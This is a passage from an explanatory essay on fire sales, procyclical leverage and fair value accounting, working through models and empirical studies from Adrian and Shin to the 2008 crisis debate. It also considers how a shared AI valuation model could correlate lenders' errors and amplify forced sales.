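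Fund investors can also cause sales by withdrawing money. A fund with 200 of loans and 100 of debt has 100 of capital, so its leverage is 2. If investors withdraw 11, selling 11 of loans would pay them but raise the fund's leverage, so it has to sell 22 to stay at 2. The Daily Upside's *Private Credit Crunch* reports that Morgan Stanley limited withdrawals from one of its private credit funds when investors asked to redeem nearly 11 percent of the shares. Such a limit prevents a forced sale by making investors wait.

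A mortgage lender's limit works more slowly. If the estimate for the $400,000 house in the earlier example drops 5 percent, the lender will offer only $304,000, and an owner who owes $320,000 needs $16,000 in cash to refinance. But an owner who keeps making the payments normally doesn't have to sell, so a falling estimate weakens buyers' demand without forcing many sales.

### How dealers changed their leverage

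Adrian and Shin compared these mechanics with US balance sheets from 1963 to 2006. Household leverage fell when household assets rose, as one would expect if people don't borrow more when their homes gain value. Commercial banks' leverage often barely changed when their assets grew, which suggests that they aimed for a constant ratio. Securities dealers, which included the big Wall Street investment banks, increased their leverage as their assets grew. They bought more in good times and cut back more in bad times than they would have with a constant leverage target.

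The paper then analyzes 235 quarterly observations of the five large independent investment banks, up to early 2008. When a bank's assets grew one percentage point faster, its leverage grew 0.83 points faster. Asset growth and the previous quarter's leverage together explained 62 percent of the variation in leverage growth.

This result is partly arithmetic. Leverage growth is asset growth minus capital growth, so any firm that expands mostly by borrowing will have a coefficient near 1. The regression shows how the banks financed their growth, but not that higher valuations caused it. *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2014) shows the same pattern in dollar amounts. Between 1990 and 2012, dealers' debt changed almost one for one with their assets, while their capital changed little.

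The 2014 paper also suggests a reason, which is that firms shrink to stay within their risk limits. At eight large banks and dealers, value-at-risk per dollar of assets rose in the crisis by more than five times its pre-2007 standard deviation. Leverage fell by a similarly extreme amount between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, and the ratio of value-at-risk to capital barely changed, as it would if firms were following such limits. The regressions, which cover the five investment banks, fit this explanation less closely. If firms kept that ratio constant, a 1 percent rise in value-at-risk per dollar of assets would lower leverage by 1 percent, but the estimated fall is between 0.38 and 0.48 percent. During the crisis itself, the relationship was close to one for one.

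The timing is a reason to doubt that risk limits explain the whole fall in leverage. Measured value-at-risk peaked in June 2009, about six months after the volatility implied by option prices peaked and well after leverage had plunged. Lenders who demanded larger haircuts in 2008 could have forced the same contraction, and Adrian and Shin describe procyclical leverage as the mirror image of rising haircuts. Whether leverage rises or falls in a downturn also depends on how capital is measured. If capital means the stock market value of a bank's shares, leverage rises, because share prices collapse while debt does not. Adrian and Shin use the capital recorded in banks' accounts because they want to explain how much banks lend.

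There is some evidence that these adjustments affected markets. In the 2008 paper, faster growth in dealers' repos (short-term loans secured on securities) predicted a fall in the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, the following week. Adding repo growth to the forecast increased the share of variation it explained from 4.9 to 9 percent.

Economists dispute whether fair value accounting caused the dealers' behaviour, since capital rules can also make leverage rise in booms and fall in busts. The more important limit on applying this evidence to AI valuation is that the dealers mostly held securities with market prices. Their behaviour shows how leveraged firms respond when valuations change daily and lenders can check them. A fund that values its private loans quarterly will probably respond later, though perhaps more abruptly.

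### Why sales encourage more sales under fair value

Firms may also sell without any rule forcing them to. Plantin, Sapra and Shin (2008), in *Marking-to-Market*, study managers who care about the next set of accounts and worry that other firms will sell first. Xu Jiang of Duke University sets out a version of the model step by step in lecture slides (in *Real effects of accounting disclosures*).

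Many identical firms each hold a portfolio of loans that will pay v. The money arrives either before the next accounts or, with probability d, after them. Each firm must decide now whether to hold the loans or sell them, and wants the highest expected value in those accounts. If a fraction s of the firms sell, the price falls to

p = δv − γs.

Here δ is less than 1 because outside buyers value the loans less than the firms do, and γ measures how far sales push the price down. The firms as a group are therefore always better off holding. Sellers reach the market in random order and the price drops with each sale, so they receive δv − γs/2 on average.

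Under fair value, a firm that holds gets v if the loans pay early. If they pay late, it must mark them at the final price, after everybody else's sales. Its expected value is (1 − d)v + d(δv − γs). Subtracting what a seller gets shows that holding is better when

(1 − d)(1 − δ)v > γ(d − ½)s.

The right-hand side grows with s if d is above one half. Other firms' sales cost a seller γs/2 on average, because on average it sells in the middle of the queue. They cost a holder γs, but only if the loans pay late. When late payment is likely, holders lose more from other firms' sales than sellers do, so each sale gives the remaining firms a stronger reason to sell. When d is below one half, every firm holds and fair value does no harm.

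Under historical cost, a firm whose loans pay late records them at their old value, v₀. A firm's expected value from holding its loans is therefore (1 − d)v + dv₀. Other firms' sales reduce what it would get by selling but don't change its accounts, so they discourage it from selling.

Suppose that δ = 0.9, d = 0.75 and γ = 0.1, and that each dollar of loans will pay 80 cents, which is also the value in the books:

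| One firm's choice | Nobody else sells | Everyone else sells |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 0.720 | 0.670 |
| Hold, fair value | 0.740 | 0.665 |
| Hold, historical cost | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Under fair value, the firm should do whatever the others do. Both outcomes are self-fulfilling, and if every firm knows v exactly, the model doesn't predict which one will occur. Both are possible for any v below γ(d − ½)/[(1 − d)(1 − δ)], which is 1.0 with these numbers.

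The way out is to assume that each firm sees v with a small error of its own. A firm with a very low estimate expects the others to have low estimates too, and sells. A firm with a high estimate holds. In between there is one cutoff, where a firm is indifferent. That firm expects half the others to have lower estimates than its own and to sell, so s = ½, and the cutoff is

v* = (γ/2)(d − ½)/[(1 − d)(1 − δ)].

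With the numbers above, the cutoff v* is 0.5, so firms keep loans that will pay 80 cents and sell only those that will pay less than 50 cents. If γ doubles to 0.2, the cutoff rises to 1.0. All the firms then sell the 80-cent loans, receiving 62 cents on average, although nothing about the borrowers has changed.

Historical cost accounting can also lead firms to sell good loans, so Plantin and colleagues don't conclude that it is better in general. Suppose the loans will pay a full dollar but the books still show 70 cents. A firm that holds its loans expects to report 77.5 cents, because most of the time the accounts will show the old value. Even if all the firms sell, they receive 85 cents on average, so they sell loans worth a dollar to report the gain. This is gains trading, in which firms sell assets that have risen in value and keep those that have fallen. In the paper, fair value does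 the most damage when assets are long-lived, illiquid and senior, meaning that their owners are first in line for repayment and so have little to gain in good times. Many private company loans fit that description, and a shared AI model would be most useful for such loans because they have no market price.

Accounting can also discourage trades that a seemingly healthy market depends on. Plantin and Tirole (2015), in *Marking to Market versus Taking to Market*, model firms that can judge their managers either by market data from other firms' sales or by selling an asset themselves. Because selling is costly, each firm prefers to use the others' data, so too few firms sell and the data become less informative. Cheap AI valuations could have a similar effect if firms stopped making the trades used to train the models.

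The cutoff model makes the strong assumption that a holder's mark reflects the whole price fall caused by others' sales. A mark from a valuation model may reflect only a fraction k of that fall, in which case the term d − ½ in the cutoff becomes kd − ½. With d = 0.75, a k of 0.8 lowers the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.2, and if k is below two thirds, sales no longer encourage more sales. Accounting rules push k down by telling firms to disregard forced sales, while an AI model that learned from every recent transaction, including distressed ones, would push k up.

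### When every firm sees the same estimate

None of these papers studies AI valuation, so applying them to it is an inference, and no experiment has tested it on valuers. The model has a single cutoff because each firm's estimate contains a small private error. If every firm takes its estimate from one AI model, and knows that the others do too, those private errors disappear and two outcomes are possible again. In the example, firms with private estimates would hold loans that will pay 80 cents. With a shared and accurate estimate of 80 cents, they might all hold or all sell, depending on what each expects the others to do.

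Sharing an estimate could help as well as harm. Firms with private estimates all sell loans that will pay 30 cents, which is below the cutoff. Firms that share an estimate could all hold these loans if they trusted one another to do so. The outcome then depends on that trust, which can change overnight even if nothing happens to the loans.

Angeletos and Werning (2004), in *Crises and Prices*, give an exact condition for a related problem, in which investors choose whether to attack a currency and win if enough of them join in. Each sees a private signal with typical error σₓ, and everyone sees the same public signal with typical error σ_z. There is only one outcome if and only if

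σₓ ≤ σ_z² × √(2π).

The errors are on a scale where 0 means that almost any attack succeeds and 1 means that nearly everyone must join for it to succeed. If the public signal is typically off by 0.1, the private signals have to be accurate to within about 0.025. If the public signal becomes twice as accurate, the private ones must become four times as accurate. These numbers don't carry over directly to loan sales, but by analogy, improving a shared model could make sudden runs more likely unless firms' own research improved much faster.

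Better private research may not solve this problem either. Angeletos and Werning extend their model so that investors first trade a financial asset and see its price. More accurate private signals then make the price, which everyone sees, a more accurate public signal. When private errors are small enough, several outcomes are always possible. Hellwig's *Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium* likewise finds that several outcomes remain possible as long as there is some valuable public information. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list this as a criticism of the global games approach, along with the difficulty of saying what the signals are in real life. A valuation service that most lenders subscribe to would be an unusually clear example of a public signal.

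If AI agents also decided whether to sell, they would probably make the same choice. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of one language model on open questions such as naming a city. When rewarded for matching answers, the copies matched 72 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. When rewarded for different answers, they still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people. These tasks were far simpler than selling a loan, and agents that coordinate well could just as easily all hold.

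Two outcomes become possible again only if firms see practically the same estimate and know that they do. Language models often vary their answers, and firms may not know which models their competitors use. Small private differences around a shared estimate can be enough to restore the single cutoff, but the shared error remains and can put every firm on the wrong side of the cutoff at once.

Suppose the loans will pay 55 cents, firms sell if they value them below 50 cents, and valuations are typically off by 10 cents. If the errors are unrelated, about 31 percent of firms sell. If the errors are almost entirely shared, there is a 31 percent chance that almost all firms sell, and otherwise almost none do. The average number of sales is the same, but selling together pushes the price down further and makes the firms' average loss about 50 percent larger.

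## How one firm's forced sale lowers the value of others' assets

When firms sell together, how far the price falls depends on who is left to buy. The investors who know an asset best, and normally pay the most for it, are usually firms much like the seller. A loss that leaves the seller short of capital often leaves these firms short of capital too, and outsiders, who have to study the asset from scratch, will buy only at a discount. A forced sale can therefore bring in less than the asset will eventually pay out.

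### When the natural buyers cannot buy

American insurers are a well-documented case. They own between a third and 40 percent of investment-grade corporate bonds, which credit rating agencies consider relatively safe. Regulators either forbid insurers to own lower-rated bonds or require much more capital against them. When an agency downgrades a bond below investment grade, insurers with little spare capital have to sell, and the same rules discourage other insurers from buying.

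In *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets*, Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2009) followed 1,179 bonds that were downgraded from investment grade to speculative grade between 2001 and 2005. The median bond lost more than 11 percent within three weeks, after allowing for general movements in yields, and regained most of that by the sixteenth week. Bad news about the borrower cannot explain a fall that reverses. The median loss over five weeks was more than 14 percent for bonds owned by poorly capitalised insurers and less than 8 percent for those owned by well-capitalised ones.

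The researchers also looked at bonds that stayed investment grade after a downgrade, and at very large sales unrelated to ratings. Neither group rebounded comparably, which points to the rules as the cause. This evidence is limited because nobody can observe a bond's true value, so the researchers had to infer it from where the price settled. In the 2011 version of the paper, Ellul and colleagues add that the price effects appear larger when the insurance industry is in trouble and other buyers are short of capital.

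### The loss that the seller ignores

Suppose each of the 100 firms in the earlier examples owns 100 of the same bond and has a leverage of 10, and that selling 1 percent of the group's holdings lowers the price by 0.05 percent. One firm marks its bonds down by 1 percent and has to sell 9. Those 9 are 0.09 percent of the group's 10,000, so the price falls by 0.0045 percent. The seller loses about 0.004 on the bonds it keeps, while the other 99 firms lose about 0.45 in total.

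About 99 percent of the loss therefore falls on firms that had no say in the sale. This is a fire-sale externality, the loss that one firm's forced sale imposes on others that hold the same asset. The seller has no reason to count the loss to others, so it sells more, and sooner, than it would if it owned all the bonds. The other firms bear the loss even if the seller's markdown was a mistake.

Chaderina, Mürmann and Scheuch (2018) found signs of this among institutions that had to sell bonds. The sellers sensibly chose bonds that had traded in liquid markets, yet the prices of these bonds fell further than those of less liquid bonds. Their explanation is that many other institutions owned the same liquid bonds and the sellers ignored the effect on them. After the researchers allowed for common ownership, liquid bonds fell less than illiquid ones, as one would expect.

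### The loop gain

The other 99 firms now have lower marks, and if they are leveraged, they have to sell as well. Let m be the price impact, measured as the percentage fall in the price for each 1 percent of the sector's assets that firms sell. After a first fall of r, firms with leverage L sell (L − 1)r of their assets, by the formula given earlier. Those sales push the price down by a further m(L − 1)r. The share of the first fall that comes back as a second fall is the loop gain:

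loop gain = (L − 1) × m.

The second fall leads to a third, smaller by the same proportion, and so on. If g is the loop gain and is below 1, the falls add up to

total fall = r(1 + g + g² + …) = r / (1 − g).

With a leverage of 10 and an m of 0.05, the loop gain is 0.45. A first fall of 1 percent leads to further falls of 0.45, 0.20 and 0.09 percent, and eventually to a total of 1.82 percent. The multiplier, 1/(1 − g), is 1.82. It rises slowly at first and then very quickly:

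| Leverage | m = 0.02 | m = 0.05 | m = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.82 | 10 |
| 20 | 1.61 | 20 | no limit |

In the last cell the loop gain is 1.9, so each fall is larger than the one before. Prices keep dropping until something outside the formula, such as a new buyer, stops them. Kohli derives the same multiplier for automated selling by investment advisers, and simulated rounds of selling reproduced it.

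The first fall can be a valuation error. Suppose the 100 firms' marks are each typically off by 1 percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average mark is typically off by 0.71 percent. When that error is downwards, the rounds of selling turn it into a 1.29 percent fall in the average mark, of which 0.58 percent is a real fall in the market price and the rest is the original error. If the errors are independent, the average mark is typically off by 0.10 percent, and selling increases this to 0.18 percent. The multiplier is the same in both cases, so sharing a model does damage here by making the first error larger, while leverage and price impact determine how much that error grows.

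### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that every firm has the same assets and leverage, and returns to its target leverage immediately. It also assumes that firms whose marks are too high buy as readily as the others sell, though, as noted earlier, they may not. Finally, it assumes that marks fully reflect each fall in the market price. If they reflect only two thirds of each fall, the loop gain drops from 0.45 to 0.30 and the multiplier drops to 1.43.

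The most doubtful assumption is that the price falls in proportion to the amount sold. Kohli uses a common alternative in which impact grows with the square root of unabsorbed sales, so selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. Suppose that selling 9 percent of the sector's assets still lowers the price by 0.45 percent. A first fall of 1 percent then grows to 1.56 percent instead of 1.82, and a first fall of 10 percent grows to only 11.5 percent. This alternative weakens large spirals but worsens small ones, because the first few sales move the price the most. An average independent error of 0.10 percent grows to 0.38 percent and an average shared error of 0.71 percent grows to 1.20 percent, so the shared error ends up about three times as large as the independent one instead of seven times.

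Price impact can also grow in a crisis. In Qiu and Han's theoretical market, dealers buy from sellers and look for other buyers, and each sale moves the price further as the dealers accumulate unsold assets. Rapp and Waibel (2025) found a similar limit among real dealers. American dealers owned by banks commit much less capital to corporate bonds near the end of a quarter, when regulatory requirements weigh more heavily, and pass bonds on to non-banks at lower prices instead of holding them. If the impact m doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 at a leverage of 10, the multiplier rises from 1.82 to 10.

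### Estimates for banks

The best-known estimate comes from Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2011). *Vulnerable Banks* uses the holdings of the 90 largest banks in the European Union, taken from the July 2011 stress tests, in which supervisors examine how banks would cope with a crisis. It simulates writing off half the value of the government bonds of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain. The direct loss is €381 billion, or 40.1 percent of the banks' capital. Each bank then sells a slice of everything it owns to return to its target leverage, and every €10 billion of sales lowers the price of that class of assets by 10 basis points (0.1 percent). This single round of sales costs the banks another 245 percent of their capital, six times the direct loss.

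The price impact accounts for much of this. The banks owned €6.7 trillion of corporate loans, so selling 1 percent of them, €67 billion, would lower the price by 0.67 percent. That makes m 0.67, more than 13 times its value in the example, and at a leverage of 10 the loop gain would be about 6. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that banks would sell their more liquid assets first, which would reduce the loss, and that loans are harder to sell than they assumed, which would increase it. Their ranking of banks is more believable than their estimate of the total loss. Between the start of 2010 and July 2011, shares of a bank one standard deviation more exposed to others' forced sales returned about 5 percentage points less, after allowing for the bank's size, leverage and direct exposure to the bonds.

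Cont and Schaanning (2017), in *Fire sales, indirect contagion and systemic stress testing*, used the same European data but allowed banks to sell only securities, mainly bonds, and estimated the price impact for each security from its trading volume and volatility. They estimated that selling €10 billion over 20 trading days would lower the price of US Treasury bonds by 0.23 basis points, Italian government bonds by 4.6, French ones by 13 and Portuguese ones by 58. A uniform figure of 10 basis points would be far too high for US Treasury bonds and far too low for Portuguese ones.

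Second, the banks in the model sell only when their leverage exceeds 33. A bank with 100 of assets and 4 of capital has a leverage of 25. It can lose 1 without selling anything, which leaves it with 99 of assets and 3 of capital, a leverage of exactly 33. If it loses any more, it sells about 5 of securities to bring its leverage down to 31.3, which restores a small margin. A bank with a leverage target would instead start selling at the first cent of loss.

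When Cont and Schaanning imposed losses on Spanish property loans, forced sales added little until the losses reached a tipping point of 4 to 5 percent, and then accounted for up to 80 percent of the total loss. They estimate that a reasonably severe official stress test would assume property losses of 4 to 10 percent, so the tipping point lies within the range supervisors already consider plausible. Over the scenarios as a whole, forced sales made up more than 35 percent of total losses and cost 20 to 40 percent of the banks' capital. However, losses of up to 20 percent on commercial property in Eastern Europe set off no forced sales. Under leverage targeting, forced sales cost more than 30 percent of capital whatever the size of the shock. This suggests that leverage-targeting models, including the loop-gain formula above, overstate the effect of small valuation errors on banks with spare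 capital.

*Simulation of Systemic Risk as a Consequence of Fire Sales* (Pekárek, 2022) combines this approach with an American one and applies it to the 2018 European stress test. Forced sales raised losses by 69 percent, so they accounted for about 41 percent of the total, close to Cont and Schaanning's figure. The agreement gives that figure only a little support, since the two models share much of their design.

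The American approach comes from Duarte and Eisenbach's *Fire-Sale Spillovers and Systemic Risk* (2013, revised 2019). Because estimates of price impact differ by orders of magnitude between studies, the revised version tracks how the losses changed over time instead of measuring their size. For each quarter from 1999 to 2016, it applies the same shock to the balance sheets of the 100 largest US bank holding companies and calculates how much capital the resulting sales would destroy. The resulting index had tripled by the third quarter of 2008, with most of the rise after 2004, and by 2015 it had settled at about 40 percent of its 1999 level.

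The banks in the study close on average about 25 percent of the gap to their target leverage each quarter. The pace of this adjustment rose by more than half between 2006 and 2008, when selling was most harmful. Faster selling and the concentration of illiquid assets at large, leveraged banks together explain about 60 percent of the index's rise to 2008. The index follows a similar path if loans are left at their old values, so it does not depend on marking every loan to market. It was also a useful warning, since banks that looked more vulnerable at the end of 2004 needed more government capital in the crisis.

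In an earlier version of the paper, Eisenbach and Duarte (2014) estimated that a 1 percent fall in the value of commercial banks' assets in early 2013 would have led to forced-sale losses of 21 percent of their capital. At a leverage of around 12, the fall itself would have reduced capital by about 12 percent. For securities dealers, the forced-sale losses would have been almost 60 percent of capital.

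### Funds, dealers and pension schemes

Studies that cover only banks can miss much of how forced sales spread losses. Finadium, a trade site, describes a simulation by researchers at the Bank of England and University College London in which banks, insurers and funds owned some of the same assets. Insurers and banks sold to satisfy regulators, while funds sold to pay departing investors. The simulation severely underestimated losses when it left out the assets that different kinds of firm had in common.

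If investors withdraw w percent of a fund's capital for every 1 percent fall in its marks, a fund that keeps its leverage constant has to sell a further w percent of its assets, and the loop gain becomes (L − 1 + w) × m. A fund without debt has no loop gain if its investors stay, but if they withdraw 2 percent for every 1 percent markdown, it sells the same share of its assets as a firm with a leverage of 3 and no withdrawals.

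Researchers disagree about how strongly withdrawals from funds move prices. Choi, Hoseinzade and Shin (2020), in *Corporate bond mutual funds and asset fire sales*, compared bonds issued by the same company but held by funds with different levels of withdrawals. This removes the effect of bad news about the company, which might drive both the withdrawals and the price. They found little evidence that withdrawals pushed prices down, and attributed this to how the funds manage their cash and other liquid holdings. But a fund can also deepen a fall in prices by not buying. Giannetti and Jotikasthira (2025) studied bond funds that normally buy when others have to sell. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, money was leaving bond funds, and the absence of those purchases helps to explain which bonds fell furthest.

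### What a shared valuation model would add

None of these studies involves AI valuation, but they show how a shared model could affect losses from forced sales, for example by changing what firms own. Cont and Schaanning measure the overlap between two firms by multiplying their holdings of each asset, dividing by the market's depth (the amount of selling per unit of price fall) and adding the results. If two firms each own €10 billion of Portuguese government bonds, the overlap is about €58 million, which is roughly what one loses if the other sells everything. For the same holdings of US Treasury bonds, it is about €0.2 million. If a shared model rates Portuguese bonds as undervalued and both firms double their holdings, the overlap quadruples.

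Firms can also be linked through third parties. Many pairs of European banks in the data had no securities in common, but when Cont and Schaanning counted links through other banks, they found that every bank could cause losses at every other, and that many banks were exposed to mortgages in countries where they did not lend.

The second route is timing. In Cont and Schaanning's formula, market depth grows with the square root of the time that sellers take. If firms that reach their own valuations spread their sales over 20 days, but an update to a shared model leads them to make the same sales in five, m doubles. In the example, this raises the loop gain from 0.45 to 0.90 and the multiplier from 1.82 to 10. Timing may matter more than the size of the shared error, whose effect in the same formula grows only in proportion to its size.

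A shared model could also remove buyers. When firms use different models, one that values a bond too low sells it to another that thinks it is cheap. If both use the same model, the second firm has no reason to buy, even if it has the money.

Kohli's simulation of AI investment advisers offers a partial test. Five days of false pessimism at a provider with 80 percent of users lowered the market by about 1.05 percent at worst, compared with 0.19 percent when the same error occurred at one of ten equal providers. In ordinary conditions, though, concentrating users on fewer models did not make market-wide selling worse. Different opinions mostly moved money between assets, while rules that cut risk after losses or a rise in volatility made everybody sell at once. The simulation covered stock portfolios without borrowing, so it provides little evidence about leveraged lenders, whose selling rules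 respond to the marks themselves.

### Where the spiral stops

Market depth is the simplest limit on this effect. A €10 billion sale barely moves the price of US Treasury bonds, so even a large shared error about their value would create only very weak feedback between sales and prices. The danger is greater for assets that rarely trade, which firms rely most on models to value.

Patient buyers also limit price falls, but they take time to arrive. Cont and Schaanning assume that no price can fall by more than half, because bargain hunters would step in before then. The downgraded corporate bonds took about 16 weeks to recover, which is too long for a firm that must meet a margin call the next day. *Simulating Stress in the UK Corporate Bond Market* simulates British markets and finds that pension funds and other long-term investors offset only part of the spiral because they moved slowly.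 The spiral was also stronger when firms were already close to their regulatory limits.

Low leverage limits the fall in prices even when buyers are scarce. Private loans rarely trade, so their m could easily be 0.5, ten times the figure in the example. A fund with a leverage of 2 whose investors don't withdraw would then have a loop gain of 0.5, and an initial fall of 1 percent would grow to 2 percent. A lender with a leverage of 10 would have a loop gain of 4.5, and only its spare capital or a buyer from outside the sector would prevent a collapse.

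## Whether fair value accounting worsened the 2008 crisis

The 2008 crisis tested these mechanisms. Mortgage bonds almost stopped trading, leveraged firms held many of them, and accounting rules required many of those firms to record the bonds at fair value. Researchers still disagree about how much damage the rules did, partly because they have studied different kinds of firms.

### What the critics alleged

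William Isaac, who ran the FDIC from 1978 to 1985, blamed mark-to-market accounting for the financial meltdown (Khan 2010, *Does Fair Value Accounting Contribute to Systemic Risk in the Banking Industry?*). Critics argued that investors panicked, and the few mortgage bonds that still traded sold for much less than the homeowners' payments would eventually be worth. Banks had to write their own bonds down to those prices. According to the critics, the write-downs used up regulatory capital, so the banks cut lending and sold assets, and banks that had been sound until then had to value their own assets at those sale prices. The American Bankers Association, according to Laux and Leuz, accepted fair value for assets that banks hold for trading but objected to it for loans and securities that banks mean to keep.

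Allen and Carletti (2008) show in theory how fair value accounting could ruin a healthy bank. In their model, as Khan summarises it, asset prices in a crisis depend on how much cash buyers have, not on what the assets will pay. Suppose a bank owns loans that will pay 100 in two years and owes 85, also due in two years. Other firms are selling similar loans to raise cash, and buyers have only 70 to spend for every 100 of loans on offer. The price is therefore 70, however reliable the borrowers are. Under fair value, the bank has 70 of assets and 85 of debt, so its regulator declares it insolvent and sells its loans. If such sales double the amount on offer and buyers have no more cash, the price halves to 35. Under historical cost, the bank keeps its loans, collects 100 and repays its debt.

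The example assumes that the loans will pay 100 and that the bank's creditors can't ask for their money before then. If the bank had borrowed the 85 overnight, its lenders could look up the price of 70 themselves and refuse to renew the debt, whatever the bank's accounts showed.

### The banks that failed

In October 2008, Congress gave the US securities regulator, the SEC, 90 days to study the question. Its staff looked at the banks that had failed that year, 25 of them by the end of December, compared with three in 2007. They concluded that fair value accounting "did not appear to play a meaningful role" in the failures, and blamed growing credit losses, doubts about the quality of the banks' assets and, in some cases, the loss of lenders' and investors' confidence. Washington Mutual, the largest bank to fail, regularly recorded less than 5 percent of its assets at fair value. Some failed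 banks reported large fair value losses, but the staff did not think reporting them had caused the failures.

Laux and Leuz found the same pattern over a longer period. At the 31 bank holding companies that failed between January 2007 and July 2009, loans made up about three quarters of assets and trading assets were negligible, so fair value rules had little effect on these banks' accounts.

This is strong evidence about why those banks failed, but critics were also concerned with banks that survived. A bank that sold bonds to protect its capital, and so lowered the values other banks reported for similar bonds, would not appear in a list of failures. The SEC was also judging rules it oversees, since it delegates the writing of American accounting standards to a private board.

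### How much capital the marks destroyed

By Laux and Leuz's figures, large American bank holding companies recorded about 36 percent of their assets at or close to fair value between 2004 and 2006. Trading assets, whose losses reduce both profit and regulatory capital, made up 12 percent of their assets, compared with 33 percent at the large investment banks. Most other fair value losses did not reduce regulatory capital as long as the bank could classify them as temporary. At the end of 2008, Citigroup had $19 billion of unrealised losses on securities outside its trading book and had recognised $2.8 billion of them as lasting.

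Citigroup's trading book, by contrast, lost more than $26 billion in 2008, equal to 19 percent of the regulatory capital the bank had at the start of the year. Among the big commercial banks, this is the critics' strongest example, though even the bankers' association thought fair value was right for trading assets.

In *A Convenient Scapegoat*, Badertscher, Burks and Easton (2011) found that writing securities down to fair value had a minimal effect on regulatory capital in a sample of 150 bank holding companies. Shaffer (2010) put the average reduction at 2.1 percent of core capital for the 14 largest banks. A bank that wanted to restore its old leverage afterward would have to shed about 2 percent of its assets. One bank could manage that, but all 14 doing it together could have moved prices in a market with few buyers.

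Badertscher and colleagues found little sign that fair value write-downs worsened the crisis. Some of their results link write-downs to sales of securities, but sales did not increase across the industry or at individual banks. The link is also ambiguous, because a bank with worse bonds would both write down more and be more eager to sell. Badertscher told his university's Mendoza College of Business that critics of fair value accounting were "blaming the messenger" for bad loans.

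### Signs that the marks were too high

If panic prices had forced banks to write assets down too far, banks should have been able to sell them for more than the value in their accounts, or investors should have valued the banks' assets above that figure. Laux and Leuz found mostly the reverse. In 2008, Merrill Lynch sold $30.6 billion of mortgage-backed debt for 22 cents on the dollar and lost $4.4 billion on the sale, so it had been valuing the debt at about 36 cents. Lehman Brothers wrote down its $39 billion of commercial mortgage securities by 3 percent in a quarter when an index of similar bonds fell 10 percent. David Einhorn, a hedge fund manager betting against Lehman's shares, made that comparison, and Lehman's bonds may have been better than those in the index.

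Three studies that Laux and Leuz review used share prices to work out how much investors paid for each dollar of a bank's reported assets. A dollar of Level 3 assets, which banks valued with their own models, was worth 20 to 30 percent less to investors than a dollar of Level 1 assets. Investors may have thought the models too generous, expected banks to sell these assets in a hurry, or disliked the uncertainty. Laux and Leuz doubt that fear of fire sales is the whole explanation. Government support in October 2008 made forced sales less likely, yet bank shares kept falling relative to the banks' reported net assets. By early 2009 the major bank holding companies traded at less than half of their reported net assets.

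Loans allow a check that doesn't depend on market prices. Laux and Leuz used the fair values that banks disclose in the notes to their financial statements to calculate the loan losses that each of the four largest banks implicitly expected. They compared these with four outside forecasts, including the one from the government's stress test. Even the lowest outside forecast was 45 percent higher than the bank's own figure at Wells Fargo and 76 percent higher at Bank of America. The stress test was meant to be cautious and influenced some of the other forecasts, but Goldman Sachs finished its forecast before the government announced the test.

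Some market prices were probably too low. In April 2008, the Bank of England estimated that an index of securities backed by home loans overstated the likely losses by more than 20 percent. But the index kept falling, and in October 2009, after share prices had recovered by over 30 percent, it was still well below its April 2008 level. The April 2008 market price may therefore have been more accurate than the Bank's estimate.

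Laux and Leuz blame the investment banks' troubles on poor investments, high leverage and short-term debt. Two hedge funds run by Bear Stearns struggled to meet margin calls, and in June 2007 the bank committed $3.2 billion of loans to them. A month later, the funds had lost nearly all their value. The funds' lenders and investors could withdraw their money, so they needed current values and would have asked for them under any accounting system.

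### Leverage and capital rules

Critics also accused fair value accounting of feeding the boom by letting banks borrow against gains they had not realised. Adrian and Shin's evidence that investment banks' leverage rose and fell with their assets seemed to support this. Later research tested the idea on 764 American commercial banks, using quarterly data from 2001 to 2013. When a bank's assets grew one percentage point faster, its leverage grew 0.36 points faster, so leverage was procyclical at commercial banks too.

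The researchers traced much of this to risk weights, the percentages by which capital rules scale each asset according to its risk. In their example, a bank has 100 of fully weighted loans, funded by 80 of debt and 20 of capital, and its regulator allows it to lend no more. If the loans gain 5 in value, the bank can borrow 30 and buy 20 of similar loans and 10 of government bonds with a risk weight of zero. Its risk-weighted assets are now 125 and its capital is 25, so it is still at the limit. But its total assets are 135, so its ordinary leverage has risen from 5 to 5.4.

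The data fit this explanation for banks close to their regulatory limit. Once the researchers controlled for changes in the average risk weight, the link between assets and leverage at these banks shrank from 0.25 to a statistically insignificant 0.09. At banks further from the limit, it fell only from 0.46 to 0.40, so other factors also contributed to the link there.

Fair value gains did not appear to lead banks to borrow and buy too much. If they had, leverage should have risen after large gains, but it fell, as it does when a firm's capital grows and its debt doesn't. Banks with large fair value gains also did not buy more assets than other banks. The results for securities dealers were similar. Laux and Leuz add that historical cost accounting would not have restrained banks in the boom, since a bank could sell a bond that had risen in value, record the gain and buy the bond back.

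This research is good evidence about ordinary quarters but weaker evidence about a panic. Fair value assets averaged only 17 percent of the banks' total assets, and regulators excluded many of the gains and losses on them from capital. The sample left out banks that had breached their capital requirements, the banks most likely to have to sell assets.

### Insurers under two accounting rules

The best evidence that marking assets to market prices caused forced sales comes from insurers. American insurers must report each trade in mortgage securities to their regulators, and during the crisis their accounting rules differed by type of insurer. Property and casualty insurers, which cover cars and houses, among other things, had to mark down mortgage bonds that had lost much of their value, and the loss reduced their regulatory capital. Life insurers could keep all but the worst-rated bonds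 at historical cost.

Merrill, Nadauld and colleagues (2013), in *Why were there fire sales of mortgage-backed securities by financial institutions*, explain why this difference matters. Insurers' capital charge is 0.4 percent of the value of a top-rated bond and 23 percent for one rated CCC, and regulators step in when an insurer's capital falls below twice its total charges.

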